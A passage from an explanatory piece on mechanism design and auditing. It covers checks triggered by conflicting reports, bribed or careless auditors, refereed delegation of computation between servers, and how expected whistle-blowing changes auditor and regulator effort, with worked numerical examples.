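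With this rule, the expected loss is at most the square of the number of agents, or 9 for three agents, however long the process lasts. The bound on the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises the bound by half.

The agents must know how one another's values are distributed. The planner doesn't need to know this, but she does need to know a minimum value that at least one agent always places on the resource. The result also guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, so the agents might settle on a different one. The guarantee for the fixed rate is weaker but covers every equilibrium.

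### A threat of checks that nobody carries out

Meir and colleagues also describe a rule with only one equilibrium, in which all reports are honest and no checks take place. The rule requires the teacher to know exactly how many students deserve each grade, but not which students.

Suppose three students deserve 90, four deserve 70 and three deserve 50. The teacher looks for the highest grade claimed by more students than deserve it. If she finds one, she retests everyone who claimed it, and otherwise she retests nobody. If a student who deserves 70 claims 90, the teacher receives four claims of 90 and retests all four students. A scoring formula then grades them so that a true report earns the highest grade on average, so the rule works even if a student's performance in the retest varies.

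No other equilibrium exists. Nobody gains by claiming too low a grade. If anyone lies, there is a highest grade that someone falsely claims. The students who deserve that grade all claim it, since none of them would claim less and nobody falsely claims more. With the false claim added, more students claim the grade than deserve it, so the teacher retests the liar, who would have done better by being honest. The same argument rules out equilibria in which students randomise.

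The honest reports act as involuntary challenges here, because a false claim of 90 stands out only when compared with the three true ones. The threatened checks serve the same purpose as off-path transfers in a challenge mechanism.

Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism and doubt that a designer would have such exact information. If the teacher believes that five students deserve 90 when only three do, two others can falsely claim 90 without triggering a retest. The incentives are also weak. With a bonus of 10 points for every student, which the rule needs to avoid negative grades, a student who alone claimed 90 instead of 70 would lose about 1.3 points. A smaller bonus would make the grades more accurate but reduce this loss further.

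### Auditors who take bribes, skip checks or make mistakes

These results mostly assume that the auditor is honest and diligent. Suppose the auditor catches the buyer in a lie about a good worth 14. An honest report would cost the buyer 13, the 4 he saved by lying plus a fine of 9, so he would pay up to 13 to prevent it. If they agree on a bribe of 6.50 and the audit rate is 4/13, lying earns him 4 − 6.50 × 4/13, or 2 on average. The designer would have to double the audit rate to 62 per cent to deter him. A corrupt auditor could also extort an honest buyer by threatening to report that he had lied.

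The verifier's dilemma makes a careless auditor harder to detect, because if all buyers are honest, an auditor on a fixed fee can write "confirmed" without looking. Nan, Tang and Ye, in *Online Supplemental Materials to Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing*, describe Wirecard, a German payments company that filed for insolvency in 2020 after revealing that it could not account for €1.9 billion. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, had approved its accounts for several years, and a company lawyer, Pav Gil, exposed the fraud.

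An auditor's honest mistakes cost truthful buyers money. If the auditor gets the value wrong one time in ten, the audit rate must rise to 34 per cent to deter lies. A truthful buyer whose good is worth 10 then loses 0.44 on average, because the auditor sometimes charges him 14 and fines him. Raising the fine and auditing less often leaves this average unchanged but concentrates the loss on fewer buyers, each of whom loses 100 if the fine is 96.

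The table sets audits against the challenge mechanisms of the earlier sections.

| | Challenges | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| **What the designer must know** | The preferences agents might have, or the evidence they would have in each state | The gain from each lie and the largest fine she can collect; often also how common each type is |
| **Informed agents needed** | Usually two or more | One |
| **Size of fines** | Often larger than any gain from lying; some mechanisms for three or more agents need only small ones | Any size, but smaller fines require more checks |
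| **Cost when all are honest** | None in exact mechanisms if all agents know the state | The cost of regular checks, unless conflicting reports trigger them |
| **Resistance to collusion** | Low if agents can make side payments | High among the agents, but they may bribe the auditor |
| **Other equilibria** | Some mechanisms have none with a wrong outcome, if the plan meets their conditions | None with lies if the audit rate is high enough, but a small budget can allow a shared lie |
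| **Bribed auditor** | No auditor to bribe | Lying can pay again, and honest agents may face extortion |
| **Careless auditor** | No effect | Lies go undetected |
| **Mistaken auditor** | No effect, but agents' own errors can cause fines | Honest agents pay fines |

### Calling the auditor only when reports conflict

In the lawsuit over the parts, the judge could hire an auditor only if the firm and the supplier disagreed. Whoever had lied would pay for the audit and a fine. Suppose the parts are defective but both parties write "sound". The firm can now write "defective", wait for the audit and collect its 100, so the shared lie is no longer an equilibrium. If only the supplier lied, it would still pay the damages, plus a fine. Both therefore tell the truth, and the judge never hires the auditor.

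This works because the two parties want opposite things. If both gained from the same lie, as the agents in the two-option example do, neither would dispute it and the auditor would never come. The judge would then have to offer a reward for exposing the lie, or make random checks.

Computer scientists use the same idea with a referee who can check very little. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, consider a client who pays several servers to do a calculation too long for the client to repeat. The client is sure to get the right answer if at least one server is honest, even without knowing which. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces this setting to work by Uriel Feige and colleagues, and describes such methods as simpler and much more efficient than those using a single untrusted server.

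Suppose two servers add up eight numbers (3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1 and 8), and one reports 36 and the other 46. The client asks both for their running totals at chosen points.

| Question | Server A | Server B | Where the dispute must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total after four numbers | 17 | 17 | In the last four additions |
| Total after six numbers | 27 | 37 | In the fifth or sixth |
| Total after five numbers | 21 | 21 | In the sixth |

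The client now only has to check whether 21 + 6 is 27 or 37. Each question halves the disputed part of the calculation, so about 20 questions are enough for a million steps and 40 for a trillion.

A real calculation involves far more than a running total, so each server sends a short digital fingerprint of the machine's entire memory at the chosen point, as Nehab and Teixeira (2022) explain in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*. The fingerprint comes from a function for which nobody can feasibly find two memories that give the same result. Once the servers have located the disputed step, one of them supplies the few pieces of memory that the step uses, with proof that they match the agreed fingerprint. The referee carries out the step, computes the new fingerprint and compares it with the one that server claimed. The server wins if they match and loses otherwise.

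The honest server wins however the other server behaves, so unlike a seller about to challenge a buyer, it doesn't have to predict the other's moves. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a working prototype for Windows programs.

The method requires a calculation that gives the same result every time and consists of steps the referee can perform. A judge could use it to settle a dispute about arithmetic in an invoice, but not to decide whether a part is defective, because that question can't be split into such steps. The method also fails if all the servers give the same false answer, because then there is no dispute to resolve.

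Disputes take more effort if one cheat can enter under many names, as on a blockchain that anyone may join, because an honest participant would then have to refute every false claim. Nehab and Teixeira design a tournament in which this effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of false claims, so a thousand false claims would take roughly ten times the effort of one dispute. But each participant has to do more work before any dispute begins.

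*Refereed Learning* notes a connection with debate between AI systems, in which competing systems argue before a weaker judge.

### How whistle-blowers can make auditors less careful

Tips from insiders can also help an authority decide where to look. In a laboratory experiment on taxes, *Whistleblowing vs. Random Audit* (2019), audits based on reports from other taxpayers targeted evaders better than random audits did. But expecting tips can change how hard the authority and the auditor look when no tip arrives.

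Nan, Tang and Ye (2025), in *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing*, model this with a firm, an auditor, an insider and an enforcer such as a financial regulator. A bad firm claims to be sound, and the following then happens:

1. The auditor decides how much effort to put into checking the accounts. More effort makes it likelier that the auditor catches a bad firm, but it costs money.
2. If the auditor approves the accounts, the insider may receive a sign that something is wrong and decides whether to report it.
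3. The enforcer sees the approved accounts and whether a tip has arrived, and decides how thoroughly to investigate.
4. If the enforcer finds that the auditor approved a bad firm, the auditor pays damages.

The auditor therefore works harder when the enforcer is more likely to expose a failed audit. Encouraging whistle-blowing has two opposing effects on this probability. Insiders report more bad firms, and the enforcer investigates those firms more thoroughly. But the absence of a tip also becomes stronger evidence that a firm is sound, because an insider who saw something wrong would probably have reported it. The enforcer then puts less effort into investigating firms without a tip, and the auditor has less to fear from approving one of them.

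A numerical example of the model shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose one firm in five is bad, and the insider's sign is right 80 per cent of the time. After a tip, the enforcer investigates thoroughly enough that it always exposes a bad firm. Without a tip, its chance of exposing a bad firm is 4.5 times the probability that a firm with no tip against it is bad. The auditor's chance of catching a bad firm is a fifth of the chance that the enforcer would expose a failed audit.

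| | Insiders never report | Half report a bad sign | All report a bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved firms without a tip that are bad** | 17.4% | 12.4% | 4.9% |
| **Enforcer exposes a bad firm without a tip** | 78% | 56% | 22% |
| **Enforcer exposes a failed audit overall** | 78% | 74% | 84% |
| **Auditor catches a bad firm** | 15.7% | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| **Bad firms that escape both** | 18% | 23% | 13% |

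If the enforcer kept investigating silent firms as before, reports from half of the insiders would raise the chance of exposing a failed audit from 78 to 87 per cent. But the enforcer reduces its effort on silent firms, so the chance instead falls to 74 per cent. The auditor becomes slightly less careful, and more bad firms escape. If all insiders report, the reports more than make up for this.

Nan and colleagues find that more whistle-blowing lowers audit quality only if the enforcer has strong incentives to investigate and the auditor has weak incentives to be careful. A strongly motivated enforcer already investigates many silent firms, so it can cut back more when whistle-blowing increases. Making the auditor pay higher damages can reverse the result. If damages were three times as high in the example, the auditor would catch 37 per cent of bad firms without whistle-blowing and 39 per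 cent if half of the insiders reported.

The decline in investigations is plausible where regulators have little spare capacity. Black (2022), in *Whistleblowing, Auditing and Enforcement*, cites research showing that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has limited resources and focuses on targets it already has information about.

In their supplement, Nan and colleagues let the firm decide how hard to try to deceive the auditor. Under similar conditions, more whistle-blowing leads bad firms to misreport more, because they face a less careful auditor. The main result also holds if the auditor sometimes accuses a sound firm by mistake.

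More baseless tips make audits worse if few whistle-blowers know anything, because the enforcer learns little from a tip and responds to it less. But baseless tips can improve audits if most whistle-blowers are well informed and many firms are bad. The enforcer then still takes tips seriously, so each extra tip triggers a thorough investigation that may expose a careless auditor.
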